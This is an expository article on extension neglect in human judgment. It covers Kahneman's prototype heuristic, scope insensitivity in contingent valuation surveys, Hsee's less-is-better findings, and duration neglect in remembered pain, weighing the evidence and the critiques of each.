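# Extension neglect: why intuitive judgments give little weight to quantity

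## What extension neglect is and how judging by a typical case produces it

Extension neglect is the tendency to give little weight to the size of a set when judging it, even where size plainly matters. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch asked residents of Toronto what they would pay to clean up polluted lakes in Ontario. Some were asked about the lakes in a single region, and others about every polluted lake in the province. Offers for the whole province were only a little higher, as Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade report in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). Presumably few of the residents would have agreed, if asked directly, that cleaning up the rest of Ontario's lakes was worth almost nothing.

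The term "extension" comes from logic, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, used it for the set of possibilities that an event covers. In work on extension neglect, it means the size of a set, such as the number of lakes, the minutes of pain in a medical procedure, or the number of people in a profession. Extension neglect is giving little or no weight to size in a judgment where size is relevant. Ignoring the number of apples in a crate when judging how they taste is not a mistake, because the number doesn't affect the taste. An extensional attribute, such as the weight of a crate of apples, is a property of the whole set and depends on all its members, as a sum does. A prototype attribute, such as the weight of a typical apple, is a property of the set's typical member and behaves like an average.

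Sample size is only one kind of extension, so the short definitions that often describe extension neglect as ignoring the sample size of a study are too narrow. Kahneman and colleagues apply the term equally to three other effects. In base-rate neglect, how common a category is barely affects the judged probability of belonging to it. In duration neglect, how long an experience lasted barely affects how people rate it afterwards. In scope insensitivity, willingness to pay (the most a person says they would pay for a good) barely rises with the quantity of the good.

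Kahneman developed the idea over several years. The 1999 article already cites a 1995 work of Kahneman's for the general pattern. It calls the process behind the pattern "judgment by prototype" and states that, unless something draws attention to size, "the size of the set has little or no influence on its valuation". In the chapter *Evaluation by Moments* (2000), Kahneman looked for a single principle behind four findings about how people evaluate outcomes. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, introduced the name "prototype heuristic" and made it part of a general model of intuitive judgment. The fullest free account is Kahneman's Nobel lecture of December 8, 2002, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. A revised version, Kahneman (2003), appeared under the same title in the *American Economic Review*.

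### From a typical member to an answer

When people consider a question about a set, its average comes to mind more easily than its total. Kahneman illustrates this with a page covered with lines of different lengths. Most people can tell at a glance roughly how long the average line is, but working out the total length takes considerable effort. Something similar happens with sets that people only think about, provided the members are alike enough to have a prototype. In experiments by Posner and Keele that Kahneman cites, observers who saw many distorted versions of a shape, but never the shape itself, came to believe they had seen it often. Kahneman suggests that averages come easily because a stored prototype lets people classify a new object quickly, while an automatic running total would have no equally obvious use. This is a guess about function, and the rest of the account does not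 depend on it.

Once people have a typical member in mind, they can use its value as the answer. Kahneman and Frederick's general term for this is attribute substitution, which means answering a hard question with the answer to an easier one without noticing the switch. It isn't limited to judgments about sets. Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked college students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the two answers was negligible when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 when the dating question did. On Kahneman's reading, the dating question evoked a feeling about one part of life, which students then reported as their happiness with life as a whole. The prototype heuristic is attribute substitution in which a prototype attribute replaces an extensional one. The prototype attribute is often an emotion. When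 people are asked to pay to save thousands of birds from oil ponds, they probably picture one exhausted bird and base the amount on how they feel about it.

Kahneman thinks respondents know which question they are trying to answer but fail to notice that they have answered a different one. Educated adults do not believe that "probable" means "similar", and they can tell a sum from an average when asked. He grants that respondents sometimes do understand the question differently. For example, people rating a basketball team's chance of winning may reasonably take the question to be about the relative strength of the teams.

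Deliberate thought could still catch the error. Kahneman uses the label System 1 for fast, effortless thinking and System 2 for slow thinking that can follow rules, and holds that System 2 usually checks System 1 only lightly. Answers to Frederick's best-known puzzle illustrate this. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but a single addition shows that it is wrong. The correct answer is 5 cents, which 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students failed to give. Statistical training does not reliably prevent such errors. Kahneman and Frederick recall a survey of 84 people at psychology meetings in 1969, some of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents' intuitive judgments showed little sensitivity to sample size, although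 most of them could have found the correct answers with a quick calculation.

Kahneman applies the account to four tasks that psychologists and economists had mostly studied separately.

| Task | What the question asks for | Extension | Prototype attribute that replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category prediction | Probability that a person belongs to a profession | Number of people in the profession | Resemblance to a typical member |
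| Pricing goods | Value of saving a number of birds | Number of birds | Feeling about one typical bird |
| Rating past experiences | Overall unpleasantness of a medical procedure | Duration of the procedure | Discomfort of a representative moment |
| Weighing samples | Probability that a sample of balls came from one urn and not another | Number of balls | Proportion of each color in the sample |

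For the extensional attribute, Kahneman requires only "conditional adding", which means that each member adds some amount to the total, and that amount may depend on what the set already contains. The hundredth clean lake may be worth less than the first, so a price that rises more slowly than the quantity does not by itself prove an error. This makes neglect harder to diagnose in pricing than in probability, where the correct answer has a formula.

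The heuristic also needs a set with a recognizable typical member. A program that covers both eagles and obscure fish protects a set without one. Kahneman and colleagues point to some evidence that people judge such mixed lists by the maximum, giving the whole list roughly the value of its most valued item. This also gives the other items little weight, but through a different process from judging by a typical case.

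### Two predictions

Doubling the number of items in a set can double the sum without changing the mean. Three items worth 6 each, {6, 6, 6}, have a sum of 18 and a mean of 6, while six such items, {6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6}, have a sum of 36 and the same mean. The account therefore predicts that a person who reports the mean when the question calls for the sum will give the same answer for both sets, which is extension neglect.

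Adding two items worth 2 each to the earlier set of three sixes raises the sum from 18 to 22 but lowers the mean from 6 to 4.4. A person who reports the mean will therefore judge the larger set to be worth less. This breaks monotonicity, the rule that adding something of positive value to a set cannot lower the set's value.

Kahneman gives an example in which a sample of balls is drawn from one of two urns, one with 70 percent red balls and 30 percent white, the other with the reverse. If both urns were equally likely at the start, the correct probability that the sample came from the mostly red urn depends only on how many more red balls than white it contains. With three red and no white, the difference is three and the probability is about 93 percent. With seven red and three white, the difference is four and the probability is about 97 percent. The larger sample is better evidence, although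 only 70 percent of its balls are red, compared with 100 percent in the smaller one. Kahneman invented these samples, and infers from earlier experiments with similar ones that people would be much more confident after seeing the three red balls.

Of the two predictions, Kahneman treats violations of monotonicity, in which a larger set is judged to be worth less than a smaller one it contains, as the strongest support for the prototype heuristic. Complete extension neglect is too strict a test, because most educated people know that size matters, and a large enough study will reject complete neglect if even a small share of participants respond to size. When complete neglect does appear, it may only mean that people care little about additional units. Such diminishing interest can flatten a response, but it cannot make a larger set of good things worth less than a smaller one. Violations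 of monotonicity can also appear even when people give size some weight. In one of Kahneman's examples, the median estimate of the number of murders per year in Detroit was twice the median estimate for Michigan, which contains Detroit. The city's name brings violence to mind, and the state's name apparently does not.

### When people do respond to size

Kahneman and colleagues wrote that extension neglect is "neither universal nor absolute". The Nobel lecture gives three conditions under which people are expected to respond to size: they know how large the set is, something reminds them that its size is relevant, and they can notice that their intuitive answer left it out. A person who judges one object, with no mention of size, is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

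A number is often hard to judge without a standard of comparison. If one person reads only that 20,000 birds die each year and another reads only that 200,000 do, both learn much the same thing, that the number is large. Other quantities are easier to interpret alone. An annual death rate of .0004 percent looks tiny to almost anyone because of its leading zeros, and Kahneman and colleagues expect people to respond to such figures.

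This is why Kahneman preferred between-subject designs, in which each participant sees only one version of a question. In a within-subject design, each participant sees several versions. If only the number of birds changes between versions, participants can hardly miss that the experimenter thinks the number is important. They can also compare each number with the others, which a single question doesn't allow. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had warned in 1982 that within-subject studies of intuition are "liable to induce the effect that they are intended to test".

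The preference for between-subject studies is reasonable when studying intuition, but it limits what the results imply. These studies show how people judge a cause presented on its own, as in a charity appeal. An official dividing a budget among several programs sees the quantities side by side, so a within-subject study is arguably a closer model of that decision. Conversely, Kahneman and colleagues point out that responding to size under some conditions does not show that people always use it correctly.

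Within-subject studies also reveal how people use size once they have noticed it. They tend to add it where they should multiply. Suppose a procedure causes either mild pain, at 2 units per minute, or severe pain, at 8 units per minute, and lasts either 10 or 20 minutes. (The numbers here are invented.)

| | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | Effect of the longer duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pain, mild | 20 | 40 | +20 |
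| Total pain, severe | 80 | 160 | +80 |
| Additive judgment, mild | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Additive judgment, severe | 8 | 9 | +1 |

Ten more minutes of severe pain add four times as much to the total as ten more minutes of mild pain. In the additive judgments, the longer duration adds one point in both cases. This is called the additive extension effect. When people notice size, they add a small constant for it when they should multiply by it. Participants seem to think something like "quite painful, but it is short", and to treat duration as one more feature of the procedure. Kahneman proposes that people anchor on their intuitive impression and then adjust it slightly for size.

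Kahneman brings together four data sets with this pattern. On a chart, the lines for mild and severe cases run roughly parallel instead of fanning out as they should. In one study, people read that an animal population in a nature preserve had declined by some percentage, and said how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to restoring it. The effects of the species' popularity and the size of the decline were separate and added up. In another, Schreiber and Kahneman played unpleasant sounds at four levels of loudness and for different durations. The data come only from listeners chosen for their high sensitivity to duration, and even they added the effect of duration to that of loudness. Novemsky and Kronzon found the same pattern when people judged the probability that someone belonged to a profession and the base rate varied. Ariely found it for painful pressure that rose, fell or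 did both over different lengths of time.

Parallel lines do not rule out multiplication. A person who multiplied correctly but reported the result on a compressed scale could produce the same pattern, because multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. Ratings of pain or importance might well be compressed in this way. That explanation is less plausible for dollars, and Kahneman and colleagues found nearly perfect additivity for dollar contributions as well as for importance ratings. However, contributions in that study were capped at $40, and a cap can also keep the lines from diverging. The consistency across four kinds of judgment is still striking.

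### Can the account fail?

The theory attributes judgments that ignore size to intuition and judgments that respond to size to deliberate thought, or System 2. If every exception counts as a correction by System 2, no result could count against the theory.

Kahneman raises the problem and replies that researchers can test the role of deliberate thought independently. Deliberate thought takes effort, and a second task competes for that effort, so people who must keep something else in mind should make intuitive errors they would normally suppress. A suppressed intuition should also affect later responses. Intelligence should protect against an error only when a problem offers some cues to the right rule, but not abundant ones. Without cues, intelligent people have nothing to notice, and with abundant cues, nearly everyone notices. Kahneman also predicts that a factor people leave out of their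 intuitive judgment will still get too little weight after they reflect.

This reply answers the charge of circularity, because experiments could refute these predictions. It is less convincing as evidence that the account of extension neglect is correct. The studies Kahneman cites on time pressure, distraction and mood concern errors of intuitive judgment in general, and the lecture describes no experiment in which distraction made people less sensitive to the size of a set. The account also leaves researchers some freedom in choosing the substitute attribute. Kahneman says that there is no finite list of attributes that people can substitute, and that psychology has no general theory of what comes easily to mind, only a list of well-supported generalizations. A researcher who picks the prototype attribute after seeing the data can therefore make the account fit many different results. Researchers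 can avoid this problem by measuring the attribute separately. They can ask one group how closely a person resembles a typical member of a profession, ask another group how probable membership is, and compare the two groups' rankings.

### One explanation or four

Each form of extension neglect already had its own explanations when Kahneman and Frederick proposed the prototype heuristic. Kahneman's main argument for preferring their account is that it applies to all the forms without changes, while each rival explains only some of them. Economists can explain a flat willingness to pay by limited incomes, but income has no bearing on how people remember pain. Some psychologists hold that people who rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" in the Linda problem have misread what the experimenter meant. Misreading a description cannot explain why people choose to repeat the longer of two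 painful immersions in cold water, or why they offer less for a set of goods when it includes extra items.

The argument is persuasive mainly because its predictions are so specific. Four unrelated causes might each make people insensitive to size, but it would be odd if they also produced violations of monotonicity in every task. The shared additive pattern supports the argument less than it first appears to, since Kahneman notes that Norman Anderson had described several other situations in which people add what they should multiply. People may simply add any two pieces of information, whether or not a prototype supplies one of them.

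A single explanation for all four tasks does not rule out causes specific to one of them, either. People who answer a question about lakes may picture a typical lake and also doubt that the government would ever clean up the whole province. Both would make the amount they are willing to pay depend less on the number of lakes. Making totals as easy to perceive as averages could separate the shared cause from the specific ones. Kahneman's example of toy blocks shows that this is possible in principle, because the total area of the blocks is obvious when they lie flat on a table and hard to see when they stand in a tower. If the prototype heuristic is the main cause, making the total equally obvious should increase sensitivity to size in all four tasks.

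## How quantity affects what people will pay

Many public goods have no market price, so economists sometimes survey people about what they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. If people judge a good by its typical member, the quantity on offer should have little effect on their answers. The best-known evidence of this is in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), a reprint of a 1992 monograph. Shoppers in Atlanta malls read that migrating birds were drowning in oil ponds, and that covering the ponds with nets would prevent the deaths. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in every group.

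Kahneman and colleagues attribute these flat offers to the image of a single oil-soaked bird, which is the same however many birds die.

According to Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the survey also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Shoppers who paid attention to the percentages saw a small number in every version. A few very large offers also distorted the averages, and after trimming them, Carson found a significant relationship between the offers and the percentage of birds saved. Carson still counts the study as evidence of insensitivity.

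Exxon sponsored the research. Its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, had spilled oil off Alaska on March 24, 1989. One issue in the litigation, according to *Fraught with Controversy* (Maas and Svorenčík, 2017), was how to value the loss of what economists call passive-use or non-use value, which is what a clean coast is worth to people who will never visit it. These people buy nothing that would reveal this value, so only a survey can estimate it. If 90 million households would each pay $30, the damage comes to $2.7 billion. Exxon therefore had a strong interest in showing that such surveys are unreliable, and the state of Alaska in showing that they are reliable.

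Both sides of the Exxon Valdez dispute hired economists. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, recounts how Exxon's consultants ran studies, presented them at a conference and published them as a book in 1993. Carson was on the other side and led the national survey that assessed the harm from the spill, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) report in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP funded another book critical of contingent valuation. Whitehead reviewed that book harshly, and discloses having worked for Florida on its damage claim against BP.

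### Measuring the response

Scope elasticity is the percentage rise in willingness to pay for a 1 percent rise in quantity. For two quantities, Q1 and Q2, and the corresponding payments, WTP1 and WTP2, it is

scope elasticity = ln(WTP2/WTP1) / ln(Q2/Q1)

An elasticity of 1 means that payment doubles when quantity doubles, and an elasticity of 0 means that payment doesn't change with quantity. The elasticity for the birds is ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.61, or about 0.02.

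Kahneman and colleagues also discuss a study of the risk from chlorinated drinking water, whose results are more favorable to contingent valuation. When the risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths per 1,000 people per year, a factor of about 600, average payment rose from $3.78 to $15.23. The elasticity is 1.39 / 6.41, or about 0.22. At that elasticity, ten times the quantity raises payment by about 66 percent, compared with about 5 percent at the elasticity for the birds. Studies therefore differ in how insensitive payment is to scope, as elasticities for the other studies that Kahneman and colleagues cite also suggest.

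| Good | Change in quantity | Change in average payment | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 times | 28% | 0.06 |
| Reduction in risk from drinking water | about 600 times | 303% | 0.22 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 times | 29% | 0.23 |

These figures depend on the unit of quantity. Carson reanalyzed another survey about the same 57 wilderness areas, in which people offered an average of $28.54 to protect one area and $78.90 to protect all of them. The elasticity is about 0.25 when quantity is measured in areas but 0.44 when it is measured in acres, because the single area was one of the largest, with about a tenth of the total acreage.

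Carson also disputes the finding about Ontario's lakes. Kahneman originally presented it as a graph, without a statistical test. From the graph, Carson estimates that people offered 50 percent more for the whole province than for the Muskoka region. That difference may still be too small, but it is larger than the usual description of "only slightly higher".

### How often surveys fail

A scope test compares what separate groups would pay for a smaller and a larger amount of a good. A survey passes if the group offered the larger amount would pay significantly more. Carson listed over 30 studies that passed and found "only a handful" that did not clearly pass. *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) adapted that list and counted 22 environmental studies, of which four failed and two gave mixed results.

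Carson reanalyzed the data from two of those four failures and so lists them as passes. In one, Schkade and Payne repeated the bird survey with people who thought aloud as they answered. The groups had only about 30 members each, and their average offers were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest offers, the averages are $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds as economic theory requires. Whether the study passes therefore depends on how one analyzes the data, but the response to quantity is weak either way, with an elasticity of about 0.08 with those two offers and 0.11 without them.

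A later count was much less favorable. *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (Burrows, Newman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of non-use values, and 27 of 59 failed the scope test, according to *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025). The two counts cover different goods. Carson's list includes hospital waiting times and hunting trips, which people have some experience of, although Carson saw no difference in sensitivity between goods that people use and goods that they don't. Whitehead also questions the grading in the 2017 chapter, which was funded by BP and counts at least one study as a failure although its abstract reports a pass.

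Neither count measures how sensitive people are to quantity, because whether a survey passes depends partly on its sample size. A large enough survey could detect an elasticity of 0.02, while a small one could miss an elasticity of 0.3.

### How large a response is large enough

In 1993, an expert panel convened for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed flaws that would make a contingent valuation survey unreliable. One was "Inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". Under that wording, a response to scope could be statistically significant and still be inadequate.

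Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) proposed an adding-up test to judge whether the amounts people offer respond enough to quantity. Suppose that one group would pay $30 to clean up a lake, and another, told that this lake will be cleaned anyway, would pay $20 to clean up a second. Apart from a small effect of having less money left after paying for the first lake, a third group asked to value both together should offer about $50. If it offers $35, the survey may pass a scope test, since $35 is more than $30, but it fails the adding-up test. Diminishing value doesn't explain the shortfall, because the $20 already reflects it.

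Desvousges, Mathews and Train found that nearly all earlier studies lacked the data for the adding-up test. They made an exception for a 2009 survey by Chapman and colleagues, but argued that its response to scope was too small, though statistically significant. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the critics had misinterpreted the survey's scenarios and that their criteria could not be applied to this survey either. If so, the survey has neither passed nor failed the test.

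The test is also hard to run. Respondents have to believe that the first lake really will be clean, and Carson argues that predictions about the size of a response depend on strong assumptions about preferences. The estimates can also be imprecise. Whitehead points out that in a later adding-up study by the same three critics, the key estimate of willingness to pay was $434, with a confidence interval from $234 to $2,062.

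Chung's study of Amazon conservation reports much higher elasticities. Participants watched a nine-minute presentation about the rainforest, in virtual reality or on video, and then said what they would pay for programs protecting 20 percent and 50 percent of it. Average offers rose from £7.20 to £12.76 after virtual reality and from £6.27 to £10.49 after video. Chung puts the elasticities at 0.588 and 0.576, using a midpoint formula. The logarithmic formula, applied to the average offers, gives 0.62 and 0.56. When participants gave real money, their donations were only about a fifth of the hypothetical ones but rose by nearly as large a percentage.

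However, each participant valued both programs. Chung calls the design between-subjects, but that term applies only to the assignment to virtual reality or video and to real or hypothetical donations. The 246 people in the final sample gave 492 valuations, and the presentation ended by showing both programs on a map. The result is therefore good evidence that people respond to quantity when they can compare two amounts, but little evidence about how they would value a single amount. It also doesn't show that video eliminates insensitivity to scope, as Chung suggests it does, because no group read a plain text description.

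Virtual reality made participants feel much more strongly that they were in the rainforest, but it did not make them significantly more sensitive to the forest's size. The prototype heuristic predicts roughly this result, because a more vivid picture of a typical stretch of forest contains no more information about how much forest there is.

### Economists' explanations

The offers imply an extreme drop in the value of each additional bird. The first 2,000 birds were worth 4 cents each, and the next 198,000 together added $8, or about 0.004 cents each. A flat response would be reasonable if additional birds were worth very little, but it is hard to see why a bird's value would fall a thousandfold once a program had saved less than 1 percent of the population. Diminishing value is a much more plausible explanation for an elasticity of 0.5 than for one of 0.02.

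Kahneman and colleagues reject limited incomes as an explanation because the sums are so small. This seems right about income as a whole, but a household may have a much smaller budget for good causes. Heberlein and colleagues interviewed a Wisconsin resident who would pay $100 to protect either one chain of lakes or all the lakes in two counties, because $100 was the most the family would ever put into such a program. A person with such a limit gives the same answer for any number of lakes, whether or not they picture a typical one.

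Another possible explanation is that people treat one clean lake as a substitute for another. Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies that count against this, in which reminding people of substitutes did not substantially change their answers. They add that, if the explanation were correct, cleaning up a few of Ontario's lakes would satisfy most of the demand for clean lakes, which would be good news for polluters. That implication is awkward, but it does not refute the explanation.

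The satisfaction of giving is an explanation that is harder to separate from the prototype heuristic, or judgment by a typical case. Kahneman and Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, which may not depend on how much good a program does. Carson replies that the motive matters little to economists as long as people would actually pay. Carson also notes that average valuations range from $0.65 for a fishing plan to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment, so people don't put one fixed price on all good deeds. That range is consistent with the prototype heuristic, which allows large differences between kinds of good and predicts weak effects only for quantity.

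Kahneman and Ritov had 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum evaluate some of 37 public issues, with each visitor using only one measure. The ranking of issues by willingness to pay was close to the ranking by the satisfaction people expected from contributing, with a correlation of 0.84, but it correlated just as strongly with political support for the programs. Willingness to pay seems to follow how people feel about an issue in general, and the satisfaction of giving may be another expression of that feeling.

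### When the larger set is worth less

None of these explanations predicts that people will pay less for a set when something good is added to it. In *Less Is Better*, Christopher Hsee (1998) asked people what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. Those who saw only a set of 24 intact plates and bowls offered $33 on average. Those who saw only a larger set, which had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers, nine of them broken, offered $23, although this set had seven more usable pieces. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one.

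Averaging explains the result, because the broken pieces lower the quality of the typical piece. This is simpler than supposing that broken saucers made shoppers suspect the whole set was of poor quality. People who saw both sets had the same reason to suspect this, yet they did not value the larger set less.

John List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, found the same pattern with real money. At a sports-card show, he auctioned either ten valuable baseball cards or the same ten with three cheaper ones added. Bidders who saw only one set bid more for the ten cards, while those who saw both bid more for the thirteen. The first group violated monotonicity while buying something they wanted rather than answering a survey.

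Hsee's paper also includes studies that don't involve averaging over a set, which matters when interpreting the replications. In one, a person who gave a $45 scarf seemed more generous than one who gave a $55 coat. In another, people would pay more for seven ounces of ice cream overfilling a small cup than for eight ounces in a large cup with room to spare. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which dozens of laboratories repeated 28 findings, replicated the scarf effect. Because a scarf is a single object, that replication doesn't test whether people average the members of a set. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) describe their replication of Hsee's work, with 403 participants, as mostly successful. That result supports Hsee's general claim, that the worse option can look better when the options are judged separately, more directly than it supports averaging.

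People can also offer less for a larger program for reasons unrelated to averaging. In a study of Kentucky horse farms that Carson reviews, people valued preserving all the farms less than preserving 75 percent of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. Heberlein and colleagues found average offers of $173 to protect biodiversity in two Wisconsin counties and $125 to protect it across the whole north of the state, which includes them. They suggest that the people they surveyed, who owned property in the two counties, cared about nature close to home. One person would pay $500 for a population of 300 wolves but only $100 for 800, expecting the larger number to provoke a public backlash. That person thought the additional wolves were harmful, so the lower offer did not violate monotonicity. Plates and baseball cards make better tests because an extra one is unlikely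 to do harm.

### Numbers with nothing to compare them with

Hsee's own explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that even an important feature has little effect on a judgment when people have nothing to compare it with. In a 1996 experiment, Hsee described two music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the new-looking one offered more. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

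The evaluability hypothesis can also explain the results for the birds and the dinnerware. Each shopper saw only one number of birds, and a person who sees one set of dinnerware notices broken pieces more readily than an unusual number of pieces. The hypothesis also explains the results for the scarf and the ice cream, which the prototype heuristic does not, so judging by Hsee's studies alone, it is the more general explanation.

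The lack of a standard of comparison explains less well how people judge quantities once they can compare them. If that were the only obstacle, people who had a standard should combine size with the other features correctly, but they tend to add size where they should multiply by it. Seeing two options together also does more than make numbers meaningful. Kahneman and colleagues asked museum visitors to rate the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a rise in a cancer among the elderly. When each problem was rated first, the reefs scored higher, 3.78 against 3.24. When each was rated second, the cancer scored higher, 4.26 against 3.62. Neither question included a quantity to evaluate, so the comparison must have changed what people considered, perhaps by reminding them that they give human health priority over ecology.

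The two accounts probably complement each other. Evaluability explains when people leave size out of a judgment, and the prototype heuristic explains what they use instead. An experiment could separate them by showing each person one set of dinnerware and stating how many pieces a typical set contains. If people value the larger set less only because they lack a standard for size, this information should remove the penalty. If they are averaging the quality of the pieces, some of the penalty should remain because the broken saucers still make the typical piece worse.

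## How duration and base rates affect judgment

Memories of painful experiences are a useful test of whether people neglect quantity even when they clearly care about it, because nearly everyone wants a painful procedure to be short. Willingness to pay to save birds is a weaker test, since people who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds or 200,000 may simply care little about the additional birds.

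### Remembered experiences

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993), Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students plotless film clips. Some were pleasant, such as a puppy playing with a flower, and others unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and each student saw only one version of each. Students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, and after each clip they rated how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

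Length made little difference to the overall ratings. On a 100-point scale, average discomfort was 55 for the short unpleasant clips and 65 for the long ones. Average pleasure was 50 for the short pleasant clips and 53 for the long ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Slider ratings showed that the unpleasant clips felt worse as they went on, which could explain the 10-point difference in discomfort without any separate effect of duration. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the worst and final moments, the correlation between duration and discomfort ratings was −0.02. They treat this figure with caution, partly because a longer clip has more time to reach a worse peak.

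The students did notice the difference in length and estimated that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones. Neglect was stronger when people relied on memory. In a second study, 96 students ranked the clips after seeing all of them. For unpleasant clips, the correlation between duration and ranking was 0.24 among students who knew about the ranking task beforehand and 0.12 among those who did not.

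Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found an even weaker effect among patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible instrument. Patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the procedure as a whole. The procedures lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour, but the correlation between duration and overall rating was only 0.03. Overall ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst and final pain. Psychologists use the term "peak-end rule" for this tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end.

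The peak-end rule implies that adding pain to an experience can make people remember it as less unpleasant. Varey and Kahneman asked people to judge someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that people judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort.

| | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
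|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ratings | 15 | 19 |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most of them still found painful, but less so. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32, 22 chose the longer trial, as did 24 of 37 participants in a second experiment that, unlike the first, did not collect moment-by-moment ratings of the pain.

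Across both experiments, two-thirds of participants chose the longer trial. An even split would already have been surprising, since the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Of the 21 students whose ratings showed a clear fall in discomfort as the water warmed, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who reported little or no relief. This is roughly what we would expect if people judged a trial by its average pain, because 30 more seconds at the same level of pain leave the average unchanged, while 30 milder seconds lower it.

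Mistakes about duration explain only part of the result. Six students thought the longer trial had been shorter, and nine noticed no difference. The rest knew which had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little effect on their choices. Kahneman later added that, according to post-experiment interviews, participants had not realized the longer trial included the shorter one.

The same effect appeared in a randomized trial of colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the physician left the instrument in place, without moving it, for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable but made the ending less painful, and these patients rated the whole procedure significantly more favorably. Random assignment matters because patients with a painful ending in the earlier colonoscopy study may have differed from the others in other ways.

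*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on remembered experiences. Peak-end scores had a correlation of 0.58 with overall ratings, and duration had essentially no effect. However, the average of all moments predicted the ratings about as well as peak-end scores did.

This weakens the claim that a few moments stand for the whole episode. People may recall the peak and the end, or they may form an impression of how bad the experience was on average. Both usually lead to similar judgments, because an experience with a terrible peak and a terrible end tends to have a high average too. The cold-water results fit both explanations. The case for duration neglect is stronger, since neither the peak-end average nor the overall average depends on how long the experience lasted, and the prototype heuristic only requires that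 people report some typical value.

Changing the order of the moments could separate the two explanations. The series 2-5-8 and 8-5-2 have the same average, but the first ends at 8 and the second at 2. Varey and Kahneman's participants were highly sensitive to whether discomfort was rising or falling, which counts against the idea that people simply average the moments. However, they were reading numbers about another person's pain rather than feeling it themselves.

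### Is it a mistake to ignore duration?

Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein argued that ignoring duration often isn't a mistake. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000), they and Daniel Kahneman agreed that a person who asks "How painful was your colonoscopy?" is asking about the worst moment, so an answer that ignores duration is appropriate. The two sides disagreed about how far this explains the low correlations between duration and overall ratings in earlier studies.

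Ariely and Loewenstein also defend duration neglect as a sensible way to store memories. Suppose someone remembers a bus journey as unpleasant and is considering a longer one. If they remember only how unpleasant the first was from moment to moment, they can combine that with the length of the new journey, without first having to work out how much of the remembered unpleasantness came from the old journey's length. On this view, which Ariely and Loewenstein think covers all but rare cases, ignoring duration leads to bad choices only when people don't know how long the next experience will last, can't control its length, and could have predicted that length from the last experience.

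Kahneman agrees that people store duration separately, but thinks the stored feeling will dominate their choices unless something draws attention to duration. As evidence, he cites colonoscopy patients who were asked about a month later whether they would choose another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray. The correlation between their preference and the duration of their colonoscopy was 0.01.

Ariely and Loewenstein reply that most of the patients had received drugs, some of which distort the sense of time. They also argue that the patients had no reason to consider duration, because four experts they asked thought that the length of a patient's last colonoscopy does not predict the length of the next. Kahneman answers the first point by noting that patients had to report their pain every minute, and that the few who took no drugs showed no effect of duration either. The second point seems harder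 to answer, because if duration varies unpredictably between procedures, a patient who ignores it when choosing has made no mistake.

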